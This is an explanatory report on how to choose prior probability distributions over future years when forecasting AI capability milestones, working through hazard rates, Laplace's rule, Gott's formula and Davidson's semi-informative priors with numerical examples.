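# Choosing a prior over future years when forecasting AI capability milestones

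## How a forecast assigns probability to each future year

Researchers, companies and governments often want to know when artificial intelligence (AI) will first reach a milestone, meaning a stated capability such as doing any remote job as well as a person. Nobody can name the year with confidence, so a careful forecaster spreads probability over many years. The forecaster starts with a prior over years, which assigns a probability to each future year and to "never", and then adjusts it using detailed evidence about current systems, spending and research. Two people who interpret that evidence in the same way can still reach forecasts that are years apart if they started with different priors.

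The arithmetic of such priors comes from survival analysis, the branch of statistics that deals with waiting times. It is usually used to study time until death, but *Survival Models*, a chapter of Rodríguez's Princeton course notes, also lists age at marriage, the gap between births and the length of stay in a job among its uses. The time until an AI milestone first arrives is also a waiting time, though that arrival happens at most once and nobody has observed it yet.

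### Yearly probability, survival and hazard

Let year 1 be the coming year, and let p(k) be the probability that the milestone arrives in year k. Together with the share for "never", these probabilities sum to one:

p(1) + p(2) + p(3) + … + p(never) = 1

The survival probability S(k) is the probability that the milestone has not arrived by the end of year k. It starts at S(0) = 1 and falls in year k by p(k), the probability that the milestone arrives in that year, so S(k) = S(k−1) − p(k). As k increases, S(k) approaches p(never).

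The hazard rate h(k) is the probability that the milestone arrives in year k if it has not arrived before:

h(k) = p(k) / S(k−1)

Any one of these lists can be used to calculate the other two. If the hazard rates for the next three years are 10%, 20% and 50%, the probability that the milestone is still unreached is 0.9 after year 1, 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 after year 2, and 0.72 × 0.5 = 0.36 after year 3. In general, this survival probability, S(k), is the product of (1 − h) over all years up to k. The probability assigned to each year is the drop in S during that year, which gives 10%, 18% and 36%. Dividing a year's probability by the survival probability at the end of the previous year gives the hazard rate, so year 3 has a hazard rate of 0.36 / 0.72 = 50%.

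Sources define *survival at t* in two ways. In *Deep Learning for Survival Analysis* (2023), as in this report, it means "the event comes after t". In *Discrete Time Models*, Rodríguez uses it to mean "at t or later", so his survival figure for year k is S(k−1) here. He also points out that with separate years the hazard is a conditional probability and not, strictly, a rate. The term "rate" comes from the continuous version, where the hazard is a risk per unit of time.

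### Two priors worked through

The simplest prior has the same hazard every year, meaning the same chance that the milestone arrives that year if it hasn't already. With a 5% hazard and no probability reserved for "never", year 1 gets 5% and year 2 gets 5% of the remaining 95%, or 4.75%. Each later year gets 95% of the previous year's probability. A uniform prior over 50 years instead gives each year 2% and rules out anything later.

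| Year | Constant hazard: p(k) | Constant hazard: h(k) | Uniform over 50 years: p(k) | Uniform over 50 years: h(k) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0% | 5% | 2% | 2.0% |
| 10 | 3.2% | 5% | 2% | 2.4% |
| 20 | 1.9% | 5% | 2% | 3.2% |
| 40 | 0.7% | 5% | 2% | 9.1% |
| 50 | 0.4% | 5% | 2% | 100% |

Under the constant hazard of 5% a year, the milestone is more than two and a half times as likely to first arrive in year 1 as in year 20. This is because it can first arrive in year 20 only if it has not arrived in the previous nineteen years, and the chance of that is about 38%. If it has still not arrived when year 20 begins, the probability that it arrives that year is 5%, the same as it was for year 1.

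Near-term weighting, which puts more probability on each of the next few years than on each later year, therefore doesn't require a belief that the next few years are special. Giving every year the same probability is a stronger claim about the process, because it requires the hazard to rise every year. Under the 50-year uniform prior, the hazard reaches 100% in year 50 only because the forecaster ended the list there.

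*The Ups and Downs of the Hope Function In a Fruitless Search* (Falk, Lipson and Konold, 1994) discusses a case from Graham Greene in which a character confuses the hazard with the unconditional probability. A host invites six guests to pull crackers from a barrel, one after another, and one cracker may hold a bomb. One guest pushes to the front because she thinks the odds will never be as good again. If the chance that there is a bomb at all is one half, the first cracker explodes with probability 1/12, the second with probability 1/11 if the first was harmless, and so on up to 1/7 for the sixth. The hazard rises with each harmless cracker, but going first gains her nothing, because each guest's chance of pulling the bomb, calculated before anyone starts, is 1/12. Later guests face a higher hazard only if no earlier guest has pulled the bomb.

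To cancel the weighting toward near-term years, the hazard must rise fast enough to keep p(k+1) equal to p(k), which requires h(k+1) = h(k) / (1 − h(k)). A hazard of 5% must rise to about 5.3% the next year to keep the yearly probabilities level, and a hazard of 20% must rise to 25%. A forecaster who believes that progress makes each year more promising than the last may therefore still assign declining probabilities to later years. For example, if the hazard starts at 5% and grows by a tenth of its value each year, the yearly probability peaks at about 6% in year 8 and then declines, although the hazard keeps growing. The timing of the peak depends on both the hazard's starting value and its growth rate.

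### After a year without arrival

When a year passes without the milestone, the forecaster removes that year from the list and scales up the remaining probabilities until they sum to one. Arbital's *Belief revision as probability elimination* describes Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising probabilities on new evidence, as eliminating the probability that the evidence contradicts and scaling up the rest. The milestone's absence rules out arrival in that year and is equally compatible with every other entry, so those entries all grow by the same factor.

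With the uniform prior, ten years without the milestone remove 20% of the probability. The remaining forty years held 2% each, and rescaling their 80% total to 100% raises each to 2.5%. With the constant hazard, ten years without the milestone remove about 40%, and rescaling restores the original forecast of 5% for the coming year and 4.75% for the next, as it would after any number of such years.

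In both cases, rescaling raises the yearly probabilities but doesn't change the hazard rates of the remaining years. A year's hazard rate is already conditional on the milestone not having arrived earlier, so learning that it hasn't arrived doesn't change the rate. For example, after ten years without the milestone, the uniform prior gives year 11 a probability of 2.5%, which is the value of h(11) under the original prior.

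Rescaling the probabilities of all remaining years by one common factor is enough only when the forecaster has learned nothing except that the milestone wasn't reached that year. Other news, such as a breakthrough or an unforeseen obstacle, can make some future years more likely relative to others.

### The share for "never"

"Never" is an entry like the rest, except that no empty year can delete it, so its probability grows with each rescaling and equals p(never) / S(k) after k empty years. If "never" starts at 20% and the other 80% is spread evenly over 50 years, each year gets 1.6%. The probability of "never" then rises to about 24% after ten empty years, 33% after twenty-five, and 56% after forty. Over the same forty years, the probability that the milestone arrives in the coming year also rises, from 1.6% to 4.4%.

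People find it hard to see that an unsuccessful search can lower the chance of ever succeeding while raising the chance of succeeding at the next step. Falk and colleagues asked 61 students to imagine looking for a letter that had an 80% chance of being in a desk, equally likely to be in any of eight drawers, or to imagine an equivalent wait for a bus that might have stopped running. After four empty drawers, the chance that the letter is in the desk has fallen to two thirds, while the chance that it is in the next drawer has risen from 10% to one sixth. Only 12 students got both directions right, and none gave a correct set of numbers. Many kept one figure fixed, either the 80% for the desk or the 10% for each drawer. An AI forecaster who gave each year 2% a decade ago and still gives each remaining year 2% makes the second mistake, because those probabilities should have been rescaled as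 years passed without the milestone.

The psychologists then redrew the desk with ten drawers, two of them locked to represent the possibility of never finding the letter. A third of a new group of 54 solved that version, but none of them went on to solve the bus problem, which more closely resembles waiting for a milestone.

How quickly doubt should grow as years pass without a milestone depends on where the prior put its probability. A commenter in *An inflection point for probability estimates of the AI takeoff?*, a 2011 thread on the forum LessWrong, calculated this for AI, starting from a 90% chance that someone would ever create it. If that 90% is spread evenly over 2000 to 2100, the chance that AI will still arrive is about 82% if none has appeared by 2050 and 47% if none has by 2090. A bell curve centred on 2050 with a standard deviation of ten years gives the same 82% in 2050 but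 only 17% in 2070, because nearly all the years it favoured have passed. A constant hazard with a mean wait of 50 years leaves 69% in 2070. The commenter concluded that old forecasts that failed should lower belief in AI only slightly, unless the forecaster had been confident of an early date. That is right about the yearly list of probabilities, but it doesn't excuse the forecasters who had that confidence.

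Giving some probability to "never" also changes the hazard. If a forecaster gives a 20% chance to "never" and an 80% chance to a hazard of 5% a year, the overall hazard is 4% in year 1, 3.5% in year 11 and 2.9% in year 21, because each year without the milestone makes "never" more likely. Unlike in the drawers example, the chance for the coming year falls along with the chance that the milestone ever arrives. The hazard also falls over time whenever a forecaster is unsure which of several hazards is the true one. Laplace's rule, a formula for estimating the chance of success after a run of failures, relies on this effect.

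### Median, mode and mean

A forecaster can summarize a prior as a single year using its mode, median or mean. The mode is the most probable year. The median is the first year by the end of which the probability of arrival reaches one half. The mean is the average of all the years, weighted by probability. The three roughly agree when the distribution is symmetrical, but priors over years seldom are, because the milestone cannot arrive before now and may arrive very late.

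With the constant 5% hazard, the same forecast has its mode in year 1, its median in year 14 and its mean at 20 years. The mode is a poor guide here because the chance of arrival in year 1 is only 5%. The chance that the milestone arrives by the mean date is 64%. The mode and median also differ in published forecasts. Daniel Kokotajlo's distribution for AI that matches top human experts, which Toby Ord discusses in Forethought's *Broad Timelines* (2026), peaks in 2028 with only a 27% chance of arrival by then, and its median is 2030.

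The mean is also the most sensitive of the three to distant years, which forecasters know least about. Under the constant hazard, about 7.7% of the probability lies beyond year 50. Moving all of that probability a hundred years later raises the mean from 20 years to nearly 28 but doesn't change the median or the mode.

If a forecast gives "never" any probability, the milestone's arrival year has no finite mean, because the average would include an infinite wait. Rodríguez notes that one cannot compute a mean age at marriage for a whole population, because some people never marry, but one can still find the age by which half of them have married. Likewise, the forecast still has a median year as long as "never" has less than half the probability.

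The other way out, he notes, is to consider only cases where the event happens, by dividing each p(k) by 1 − p(never). The mean is then defined again, but it is conditional on the event happening. In the mixture above, with 20% on "never", the median is year 20. Among the cases where the milestone does arrive, the median is year 14 and the mean is 20 years. A forecaster who gives a median of 14 years without adding "if it ever happens" therefore understates the overall median by six years.

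### What counts as arrival

Each figure so far applies to a particular definition of the milestone. Ord quotes forecasts for AI that could replace 99% of current fully remote jobs, and a survey question about machines that do every task "better and more cheaply than human workers". The survey's milestone also covers physical work and cost. If one milestone includes all of another's requirements and adds more, the stricter milestone has a survival probability at least as high in every year, a median no earlier, and at least as high a probability of never being reached.

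The definition of a milestone can greatly change its forecast date. Ord wants to date the point at which AI changes civilisation, and he suggests several ways to mark it, including AI that could take over from humanity if its aims were wrong, AI that has made half of all people permanently unemployable, and AI that has doubled the pace of technological progress. Suppose, for illustration, that each of these three had a hazard of 5% a year and that they arrived independently. The median arrival would be in year 14 for each one taken alone, year 5 for the first of the three, and year 31 for the last. The three would tend to arrive closer together than this, but the choice between requiring any of them and requiring all of them could still matter more than most disagreements about the hazard itself.

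A vague definition also makes the hazard rate hard to apply, because the rate holds only "if the milestone has not arrived before", and forecasters may be unable to tell whether it has. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a loose term for AI about as capable as humans across the board, and Ord expects that people might struggle to name the year it arrived even after AI has crossed their own threshold for it. He cites a February 2026 piece in *Nature* arguing that current systems already qualify, though he would set the bar somewhat higher. If forecasters accept that argument, they have no probability left to assign to future years. Those who reject it need to choose, before assigning a probability to any year, a test that today's systems fail and that a later system could be seen to pass.

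## Priors that assume almost nothing about the date

A forecaster who has fixed a test for the milestone may want to start with an ignorance prior, which uses no knowledge of a process except how long it has gone without success. Here, that means setting aside everything known about AI except that no system has passed the test yet. If the future has no last year, an ignorance prior can't give every future year the same probability, because the probabilities have to add up to 1. Any probability above zero would eventually exceed that total. A chance of one in a million per year, for example, uses up all the probability in a million years and leaves none for later years. The only other option is to give every year a probability of zero, and then the total is zero.

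Because the yearly probabilities must add up to one, the forecaster has to either name a last year or let the probabilities fall. Over an endless future, at most 100 years can have a probability of 1% or more, and at most 1,000 can have 0.1% or more, so the probabilities must eventually shrink toward zero. The decline need not start next year, though. A prior that rises until 2070 and then falls can add up to one, as can a prior that peaks in 2027, so giving more weight to near-term years needs a further argument.

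The weights also have to decline fast enough for their sum to be finite. If year k gets a weight of 1/k, the weights add up to 5.2 over the first 100 years, 7.5 over the first 1,000 and 9.8 over the first 10,000. The total grows without limit, so a prior with those weights still needs a last year. With weights of 1/k², the total approaches about 1.64, so the prior can cover an endless future.

### Laplace's rule

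Pierre-Simon Laplace published the best-known ignorance prior in 1774. Applied to research, it treats each year as a trial with the same unknown chance of success, and assumes that every value of that chance from 0 to 1 is equally likely at the outset. This is like drawing one random number between 0 and 1 for the unknown chance, then another for each year, and counting a year as a success if its number is lower than the first.

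After n failures in a row, the number drawn for the chance must be the smallest of the n+1 random numbers drawn so far. The next trial succeeds only if its number is smaller still. That number is equally likely to take any of the n+2 places in the ranking, so the probability of success is 1/(n+2). More generally, after s successes in n trials, the probability that the next one succeeds is (s+1)/(n+2).

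Norton recounts how Laplace applied the formula to a bet on whether the sun will rise tomorrow. Laplace took recorded history to be five thousand years, or about 1.8 million days. Since the sun had risen on every one of them, the formula puts the chance that it fails to rise tomorrow at about one in 1.8 million.

Under Laplace's rule, the probability that an unbroken run of n trials continues for another z trials is (n+1)/(n+z+1) (Wagenmakers, Zabell and Gronau, 2023, *J. B. S. Haldane's Rule of Succession*). Before any trial, the probability that the first success comes on trial k is therefore 1/(k(k+1)), or 1/2, 1/6, 1/12 and so on. These probabilities add up to one, so Laplace's rule is a prior over years, and they fall roughly as 1/k². The hazard rate also falls, as it does whenever the true hazard is uncertain.

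Suppose AI research dates from 1956, when a summer workshop at Dartmouth College gave the field its name, and that 2026 ends without the milestone. That makes 70 yearly failures. Laplace's rule then gives the milestone a 1/72 (1.4%) chance of arriving in 2027 and a 10/81 (12.3%) chance of arriving by the end of 2036.

### Cutting years into days

Laplace's rule requires a number of trials, but time has no natural division into trials. Sevilla and Erdil (2022), in *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule*, illustrate the problem with two seismologists who have watched an invented region for ten years without an earthquake. One treats the decade as a single failed trial and gets a 2/3 chance of another decade without an earthquake. The other treats it as ten failed one-year trials and gets 11/21, or 52%. If the decade is divided into N equal trials, the probability is (N+1)/(2N+1), which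 approaches one half as the trials get shorter.

The seismologists disagree because they started with different priors. Before any observation, the first gave a quiet decade a probability of 1/2 and the second gave it 1/11, although both thought they were assuming nothing.

Sevilla and Erdil remove the dependence on units by making the trials ever shorter, an idea they credit to Eric Neyman. Cut the T years of failure into N equal trials. The next t years hold N × t/T trials of the same length, so Laplace's rule gives this probability of no success in that time:

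(N + 1) / (N + N × t/T + 1)

As N grows, the two 1s stop mattering and the fraction approaches

1 / (1 + t/T)

With T = 70 and t = 10, the chance of no arrival is 70/80, so the chance of arrival by the end of 2036 is 12.5%. This is close to the 12.3% from yearly trials because a year is short compared with the 70-year record. Ten-year trials would give 11.1%.

A more principled way to derive the formula starts with a rate of events per unit of time instead of a chance per trial. If switching from years to days must leave the prior unchanged, the weight on each rate has to be proportional to one divided by that rate. This prior works when the record contains successes, but it needs a patch for an unreached milestone, whose record contains none. Sevilla and Erdil applied it to a record of three large earthquakes in Chile and got a 62% chance of another by 2030, against 76% from Laplace's rule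 with monthly trials. With a record of fourteen, they got 56%, against about 60% from Laplace's rule with yearly trials. The methods agree more closely when the record contains more successes.

With no successes, the scale-free prior puts so much weight on rates near zero that it gives zero chance of ever seeing an event. Sevilla and Erdil therefore add one imaginary success, which restores 1/(1+t/T). This is equivalent to giving every rate equal weight, however high. The resulting rule still doesn't depend on the unit of time, but it favors early arrival. Sevilla and Erdil acknowledge that the added success makes low rates unlikely by construction and that the rule will mislead when there is good reason to expect a long wait.

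### Gott's formula

The astrophysicist J. Richard Gott reached the same expression in 1993 while estimating how long things last. If someone observes a thing at a random moment in its life, the fraction of that life already over is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. The future is at least Y times as long as the past when that fraction is no more than 1/(1+Y), which has probability 1/(1+Y). In this case, the thing that lasts is the absence of the milestone, which has continued for T years so far. Setting Y = t/T gives a probability of T/(T+t) that it continues for at least t more years, which is the repaired rule.

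Gott traced the idea to a visit to the Berlin Wall in 1969, when the Wall was eight years old. He gave it a 50% chance of lasting another 2⅔ to 24 years, and it fell 20 years later. The same method gives a median wait for an AI milestone of 70 years from the end of 2026, with a 95% interval from under two years to 2,730 years. The median date also moves later as time passes without the milestone. It is 2096 now, but will be 2116 if the milestone hasn't been reached by the end of 2036.

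Caves (2000), in *Predicting Future Duration from Present Age*, argued that the random-moment argument supports none of these predictions. It applies only to an observer who doesn't know how old the thing is. Once the age is known, the observer should rescale the prior, just as a forecaster should after a year without the milestone. An atom with a fixed chance of decaying each minute is no more likely to survive the next minute because it has already lasted 15. Gott's formula also wrongly gives a woman celebrating her 50th birthday a one-in-three chance of living past 150.

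Caves also offered Gott a set of bets. In 1999 he collected the ages of 24 dogs belonging to people in his department and proposed a $1,000 wager on each of the six over ten years old. Caves would win if the dog died before reaching twice its age at the time, and he gave Gott odds of two to one. Gott declined. Caves (2008) reported in *Predicting future duration from present age* that all six dogs had died and that he would have won every bet.

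The formula is still correct for one prior. If the weight on each total duration D falls as 1/D², then ruling out durations shorter than the present age and rescaling gives exactly 1/(1+Y). Gott defended his rule with a prior falling as 1/D, but that derivation leaves out the fact that an observer's chance of finding something in progress is proportional to how long it lasts. Sevilla and Erdil also derive their rule from weights of 1/k² on the length of the wait. Gott's formula, Laplace's rule with very short trials, and an inverse-square prior on total duration therefore all give the same forecast.

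Caves would allow that prior only when the forecaster can identify no time scale. Baseball is a case where one exists. The Chicago White Sox had not won the World Series since 1917, and in 1996 Gott's formula gave them a 10% chance of winning by 2005. Treating all 30 clubs as equally likely to win each year gives 26%. They won in 2005, which proves little by itself, but the second estimate took into account how many clubs compete each year, while Gott's formula used only the length of the drought.

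Some people defend the formula for cases where such knowledge is scarce. *Technosignatures longevity and Lindy's law* (2024), a paper on detectable signs of alien technology, uses a related pattern called Lindy's law, in which remaining life expectancy is proportional to present age. It cites Toby Ord's finding that many different mechanisms produce this pattern, which makes it a reasonable guide when little is known about lifespans. Whether this argument applies to AI depends on whether the forecaster knows as little about when a milestone will arrive.

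### What each rule gives for AI

The log-uniform prior is also meant to be neutral about scale. It gives equal probability to equal ratios, so a wait of 1 to 10 years is as likely as a wait of 10 to 100. If waits are counted in whole years, a wait of k years gets a weight of 1/k, and the forecaster must choose the longest wait allowed. The table compares this prior with the repaired rule and with a uniform prior that ends in 2100.

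| Prior | Arrival in 2027 | Arrival by end of 2036 | Arrival by end of 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repaired rule, effort from 1956 | 1.4% | 12.5% | 51% |
| Repaired rule, effort from 2012 | 6.7% | 42% | 84% |
| Uniform, 2027 to 2100 | 1.4% | 13.5% | 100% |
| Weights 1/k, waits of 1 to 100 years | 19% | 56% | 94% |
| Weights 1/k, waits of 1 to 1,000 years | 13% | 39% | 65% |

The forecaster in all five rows claims to know almost nothing about the date, yet the ten-year figures range from 12.5% to 56%. The priors also differ in how heavily they weight the near term. 2027 is about 1.3 times as likely as 2036 under the repaired rule with effort from 1956, and ten times as likely with weights of 1/k.

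The rules give different answers because they differ in which scale they treat as unknown. A forecaster who uses the repaired rule is unsure of the scale of the whole effort, past and future together, so after 70 years, a remaining wait of one year would be a strange coincidence. A forecaster who puts 1/k weights on the remaining wait is unsure only of the scale of that wait, so the 70 years of failure don't affect the answer. A uniform prior to 2100 treats no scale as unknown, because the forecaster has set it at 74 years.

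The log-uniform prior depends heavily on the year from which the wait is counted. If k counts years since 1956 instead of 2026, with the same 1/k weights and the same last year, 2126, the waits still possible are 71 to 170 years. The nearest year then has about 2.4 times the weight of the last one, instead of 100 times, and the chance of reaching the milestone within ten years drops from 56% to 15%. If the total wait since 1956 can be as long as 1,000 years, that chance drops to 5%.

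The ten-year chance also depends on the prior's cut-offs. Ending the uniform prior in 2200 lowers it from 13.5% to 5.7%. The log-uniform prior needs a minimum wait as well as a maximum, and the minimum is easy to miss. A range of 1 to 100 years excludes waits shorter than a year. Counting the same century in months, with waits of 1 to 1,200 months, raises the ten-year chance from 56% to 70%. The log-uniform prior therefore depends on units, as Laplace's rule does, even though it is meant to avoid favouring any scale.

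The repaired rule's result is sensitive to the year from which failures are counted. A forecaster might argue that research before 2012, when a deep neural network won a leading image-recognition contest by a wide margin, is weak evidence about present methods. Only 14 years of failure then count, and the chance of success within ten years is 10/24, or about 42%. A sensible guideline is to start counting when success first became a serious possibility, but people who disagree about AI's prospects will also disagree about when that was. Weighting the two start dates equally gives 27%, but this average is only as well supported as the choice of weights.

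Choosing a start date can affect the forecast in the same way as choosing an end date. The repaired rule gives a probability of 10/(T+10) that the milestone arrives within ten years, while a uniform prior over the next m years gives 10/m, so the two agree when m = T + 10. Starting the clock in 2012 therefore gives the same ten-year probability as assuming that the milestone will certainly arrive by the end of 2050 and is equally likely in every year until then. The 12.5% and 13.5% in the table are close because of the choice of 1956 and 2100, so their closeness is not evidence that either figure is right.

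### Ord and MacAskill on uniform and declining priors

Ord and William MacAskill, both philosophers, debated this choice online while discussing whether the present is the most influential time there will ever be. MacAskill began with a rough estimate of a million centuries to come, which gave this century a prior probability of one in a million. Counting only the first tenth of civilisation's history raised it to one in 100,000. To raise that to one in ten, the evidence would have to be about 10,000 times as probable if this century were the most influential as if it were not, and he didn't think informal arguments could be that strong.

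Ord replied that the result depended mostly on the uniform prior. He argued that when a range extends indefinitely in one direction, the probabilities should decline along it instead of staying level up to an arbitrary end. He added that some decisive events, such as human extinction, can happen only once, so an early occurrence rules out a later one. If the hazard of such an event is constant and known, its probability declines exponentially over time, which is also the shape that maximum-entropy arguments favour when the mean wait is known. The decline is slower if the hazard is unknown, as in Laplace's rule. Ord also presented that rule as a prior for unprecedented events at a seminar of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute (FHI).

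After 2,000 centuries of *Homo sapiens* without such an event, Laplace's rule gives it a chance of about one in 2,000 this century. Ord slightly preferred the Jeffreys prior, which puts more weight on chances near 0 and 1 than on those in between, and gives about one in 4,000. He then proposed counting people instead of centuries. Roughly a twentieth of everyone who has ever lived is alive today, so Laplace's rule gives about one in 20 and the Jeffreys prior about one in 40. The gap between one in 100,000 and one in 20 comes entirely from the choice of prior and unit of counting.

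MacAskill objected that Ord had changed the proposition. Exactly one time is the most influential, just as exactly one person is the strongest who will ever live. If only three people ever exist, their probabilities of being the strongest must add up to 1, but Laplace's rule makes them add up to 3/4. Ord agreed that he wouldn't use the rule for such superlatives when the total population is known. The objection doesn't apply to an AI milestone. A milestone can be reached for the first time only once, and it may never be reached, so its probabilities over any fixed list of years needn't add up to 1.

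MacAskill's complaint about start dates does carry over to AI milestones. He asked whether the count should begin with the information age, the industrial revolution, the first civilisations, the origin of *Homo sapiens* or the origin of mammals, since each gives a very different prior. Ord accepted that a fuzzy starting point makes the rule less appropriate without modification, but noted that counting people reduces the problem because early populations were so small. When other participants debated whether this favoured the uniform prior, one thought both sides were equally arbitrary, and another replied that a uniform prior over all of history needs a chosen start and end, while Laplace's rule needs only a start. That advantage disappears for an AI milestone, because a uniform prior over future years starts from today and so needs only an end date, just as the repaired rule needs only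 a start date.

Ord's general point still holds, because any prior over an endless future must eventually decline. But it doesn't establish how fast the prior should decline over the next few decades, the period most AI forecasts cover.

### An even chance on the first try

Critics of Laplace's rule point out that it gives the first trial a 50% chance of success, since the chance after n failures is 1/(n+2) and n starts at 0. A forecaster who applied the rule to yearly trials at the end of 1956 would have given human-level AI a 50% chance of arriving by the end of 1957. The ten-year forecast is worse, and it depends on the length of a trial. The chance of success by the end of 1966 is 50% if one trial is a decade, 91% if it is a year and over 99.9% if it is a day.

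Seventy years of failure only partly offset the effect of giving the first trial a 50% chance of success. If the forecaster sets that probability at 1% instead, the chance of arrival in the ten years after 2026 falls from 12.3% to 5.6%. The Jeffreys prior also gives the first trial a 50% chance, but it puts more weight on very low yearly chances of success and yields about 6.4% for the same ten years.

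The repaired rule has no first trial, but the problem remains in another form. When the record (T) is much shorter than the forecast period (t), the rule puts the probability of failure, 1/(1+t/T), close to zero. Sevilla and Erdil warn against using it in such cases. At the end of 1957, after one year of failure, the rule would have given a 91% chance of success in the next ten years.

A fairer test begins after ten years, when the record and the forecast have the same length. Someone who used the repaired rule at the end of 1966 would have given the milestone a 50% chance of arriving in the following decade. The figure would have been 33% in 1976, 25% in 1986, and 14% by 2016. If 2026 ends without the milestone, all six decades will have passed without it. The probability of that outcome was one in seven under the rule, and would have been 55% under a constant hazard of 1% a year. The record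 thus favours the slower hazard by about four to one, which is evidence that the rule predicts the milestone too early, though not enough to discard the rule.

### Room for "never"

Laplace's rule also gives zero probability to a milestone never being reached, because the chance of no success in n trials is 1/(n+1), which shrinks to zero as n grows. Mathematicians disliked this because it means that no number of confirmed cases can make a general law probable. For example, every even number from 4 up to 4 × 10^18 has been found to be the sum of two primes, yet the rule gives zero probability to the claim that every even number above 2 is.

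Wagenmakers and colleagues describe the remedy that the biologist J. B. S. Haldane proposed in 1932. He put half the prior on the claim that no exception will ever occur and gave the other half to Laplace's rule. After n cases without an exception, the probability that there will never be one is (n+1)/(n+2). The chance of an exception on the next case is 1/(n+2)², far below the 1/(n+2) that Laplace's rule gives.

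This seems reasonable for prime numbers. For AI, after 70 yearly failures, it makes "never" 98.6% likely and leaves a 0.17% chance of arrival within ten years. The initial 50% share for "never" explains only part of this, because a 10% share would still have grown to 89%. Laplace's rule gave 70 straight failures a probability of only 1/71, so any hypothesis that predicted failure becomes much more likely after them. If the other half of Haldane's prior instead starts from a first-trial probability of 1%, the same 70 failures raise "never" from 50% to only 63%. How much a long run of failures should increase belief in "never" depends heavily on how confident the forecaster was of an early success.

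## Priors built from the record of other technologies

The history of other technologies gives a forecaster some idea of how likely AI was to succeed early. Ambitious research projects rarely reach their goal in the first year, so even someone who knew nothing about AI could have rejected the 50% that Laplace's rule gives the first trial. Tom Davidson turned this observation into a forecasting method in *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines* (2021), a report for the funder Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving).

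Davidson imagines someone who went into isolation in 1956 and has since learned only how much effort went into AI research each year and that nobody had built AGI. By AGI he means a computer program, or set of programs, that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human and at no greater cost. He asks what that person could reasonably believe in 2021 about when AGI will arrive. He calls the answer a "semi-informative" prior because it draws on general knowledge of how research goes but not on what AI systems can do.

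### Four inputs and an update rule

Davidson keeps the assumption behind Laplace's rule that every trial has the same unknown chance of success. The forecaster then chooses four inputs:

- The first-trial probability, f, is the chance of success assigned to the very first trial, before any failure.
- The number of virtual successes, v, sets how fast repeated failure lowers the estimated chance.
- The start date determines which failures count.
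- The definition of a trial determines how many failures there have been. Here a trial is a calendar year, though Davidson also defines trials by computing power and by research effort.

After n failures in a row, the next trial succeeds with probability

v / (v/f + n)

Davidson writes this as 1/(N + n/v), where N is 1/f. Multiplying the top and bottom by v gives the formula above.

The term "virtual successes" makes sense if the forecaster imagines having watched v/f trials before the research began, v of which succeeded. The estimate is then the share of successes among all trials, imagined and real. Laplace's rule corresponds to two imagined trials with one success, which gives 1/(n+2). Setting f = 1/300 and v = 1 corresponds to 300 imagined trials with one success, which gives 1/(n+300).

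Suppose f is 1/100 and a century passes without success. The yearly chance then falls to 1/200 if v is 1, to 1/1100 if v is 0.1, and to 1/110 if v is 10. Davidson thinks the fall to 1/1100 is too large, because a long run of failures is not very surprising when the yearly chance is 1/100. He thinks the fall to 1/110 is too small, because a forecaster who knows so little about the task should learn more from a century of failure. He prefers values of v between 0.5 and 1. A lower value would suit someone who expects the task to be either very easy or very hard, and a higher one would suit someone with many similar projects to compare it with.

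The yearly probabilities that follow from f and v form a beta-geometric distribution. With v = 1, the survival probability after k years of effort has a simple form:

S(k) = (1/f − 1) / (1/f − 1 + k)

For f = 1/300, the probability that the milestone has not arrived after k years is 299/(299+k), so it has an even chance of arriving within 299 years. The probability of first arrival in a given year falls slowly, from 0.33% in year 1 to about a quarter of that in year 299. The chance that the wait exceeds 10,000 years is about 3%, and lowering v to 0.5 raises it to 12%.

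### The forecast for 2036

Davidson's central case for calendar years uses f = 1/300, v = 1 and a start in 1956. By the end of 2020 there had been 64 failures, so the chance of arrival in 2021 was 1/364. The chance of no arrival in the sixteen years from 2021 through 2036 was 363/379, so the chance of arrival was 16/379, or 4.2%.

If 2026 ends without the milestone, there will have been 70 failures and ten years will remain. The chance of arrival by the end of 2036 is then 10/379, or 2.6%. Nearly all of the drop comes from the shorter window. The six extra failures lower the chance for the coming year only from 1/364 to 1/370. A ten-year forecast made at the end of 2020 would have been only 2.7%.

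| First-trial probability | Arrival within 100 years of the start | Arrival by end of 2036, seen from end of 2020 | Arrival by end of 2036, seen from end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 (Laplace's rule) | 99% | 20% | 12.3% |
| 1/50 | 67% | 12% | 7.8% |
| 1/100 | 50% | 8.9% | 5.6% |
| 1/300 | 25% | 4.2% | 2.6% |
| 1/1000 | 9% | 1.5% | 0.9% |
| 1/3000 | 3% | 0.5% | 0.3% |

A low first-trial probability makes the start date much less important. Moving the start from 1956 to 2012 more than tripled the ten-year forecast from the repaired Laplace's rule. With f = 1/300, the same move raises it only from 2.6% to 3.1%, because the 299 imagined failures outnumber the real ones. Davidson's central case is equivalent to Laplace's rule with a start in 1658.

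If the start date is very early, ancient years should count for less than modern ones, because technology advanced far more slowly in ancient times. If the start date is 5000 BC, on the grounds that people have tried to automate their work since then, and every year counts as a full trial, the chance of arrival by 2036 drops to 0.2%. Davidson instead weights each year by world population, by economic growth or by growth in French income per person, which stands in for technological progress. The years from 5000 BC to 1956 then amount to between 139 and 220 modern ones, and the forecast from 2020 is about 3%.

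The length of a trial also stops mattering if the forecaster chooses f, the first-trial probability, to match an estimated chance of success over a fixed period. Suppose the chance of success in the first twenty years is 10%. This requires f = 1/181 with yearly trials and f = 1/2161 with monthly trials. For a forecaster in 2020, both give a 6.2% chance of arrival by 2036. Laplace's rule doesn't allow this adjustment because it fixes f.

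### Choosing the first-trial probability

Davidson chooses f with the help of reference classes, which are groups of past cases that resemble the present one in some way. For each class he asks how often success came, or how long it took, and works out the f that would match. With v = 1, a chance q of success within m years corresponds to

1/f = 1 + m(1 − q)/q

For example, a 25% chance within 100 years gives 1/f = 301, which he rounds to 300.

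Davidson considers ambitious but feasible technologies that a serious scientific field is trying to build the most relevant class. His supplement *Don't rule out AGI in the first 100 years of trying* counts a technology as feasible if a large share of experts think it will eventually be possible and a reasonable share think it may be possible within decades. He lists 11 successes, with a median time of 75 years. Taken at face value, that median implies f = 1/76 and a 10% chance of AGI by 2036, as seen from 2020. But the list omits failed projects, and AGI may be harder than the technologies on it. He therefore conservatively estimates a 25% chance of success in the first century, which gives f = 1/300. This correction cuts the 2036 forecast by more than half, and its size is a matter of judgement.

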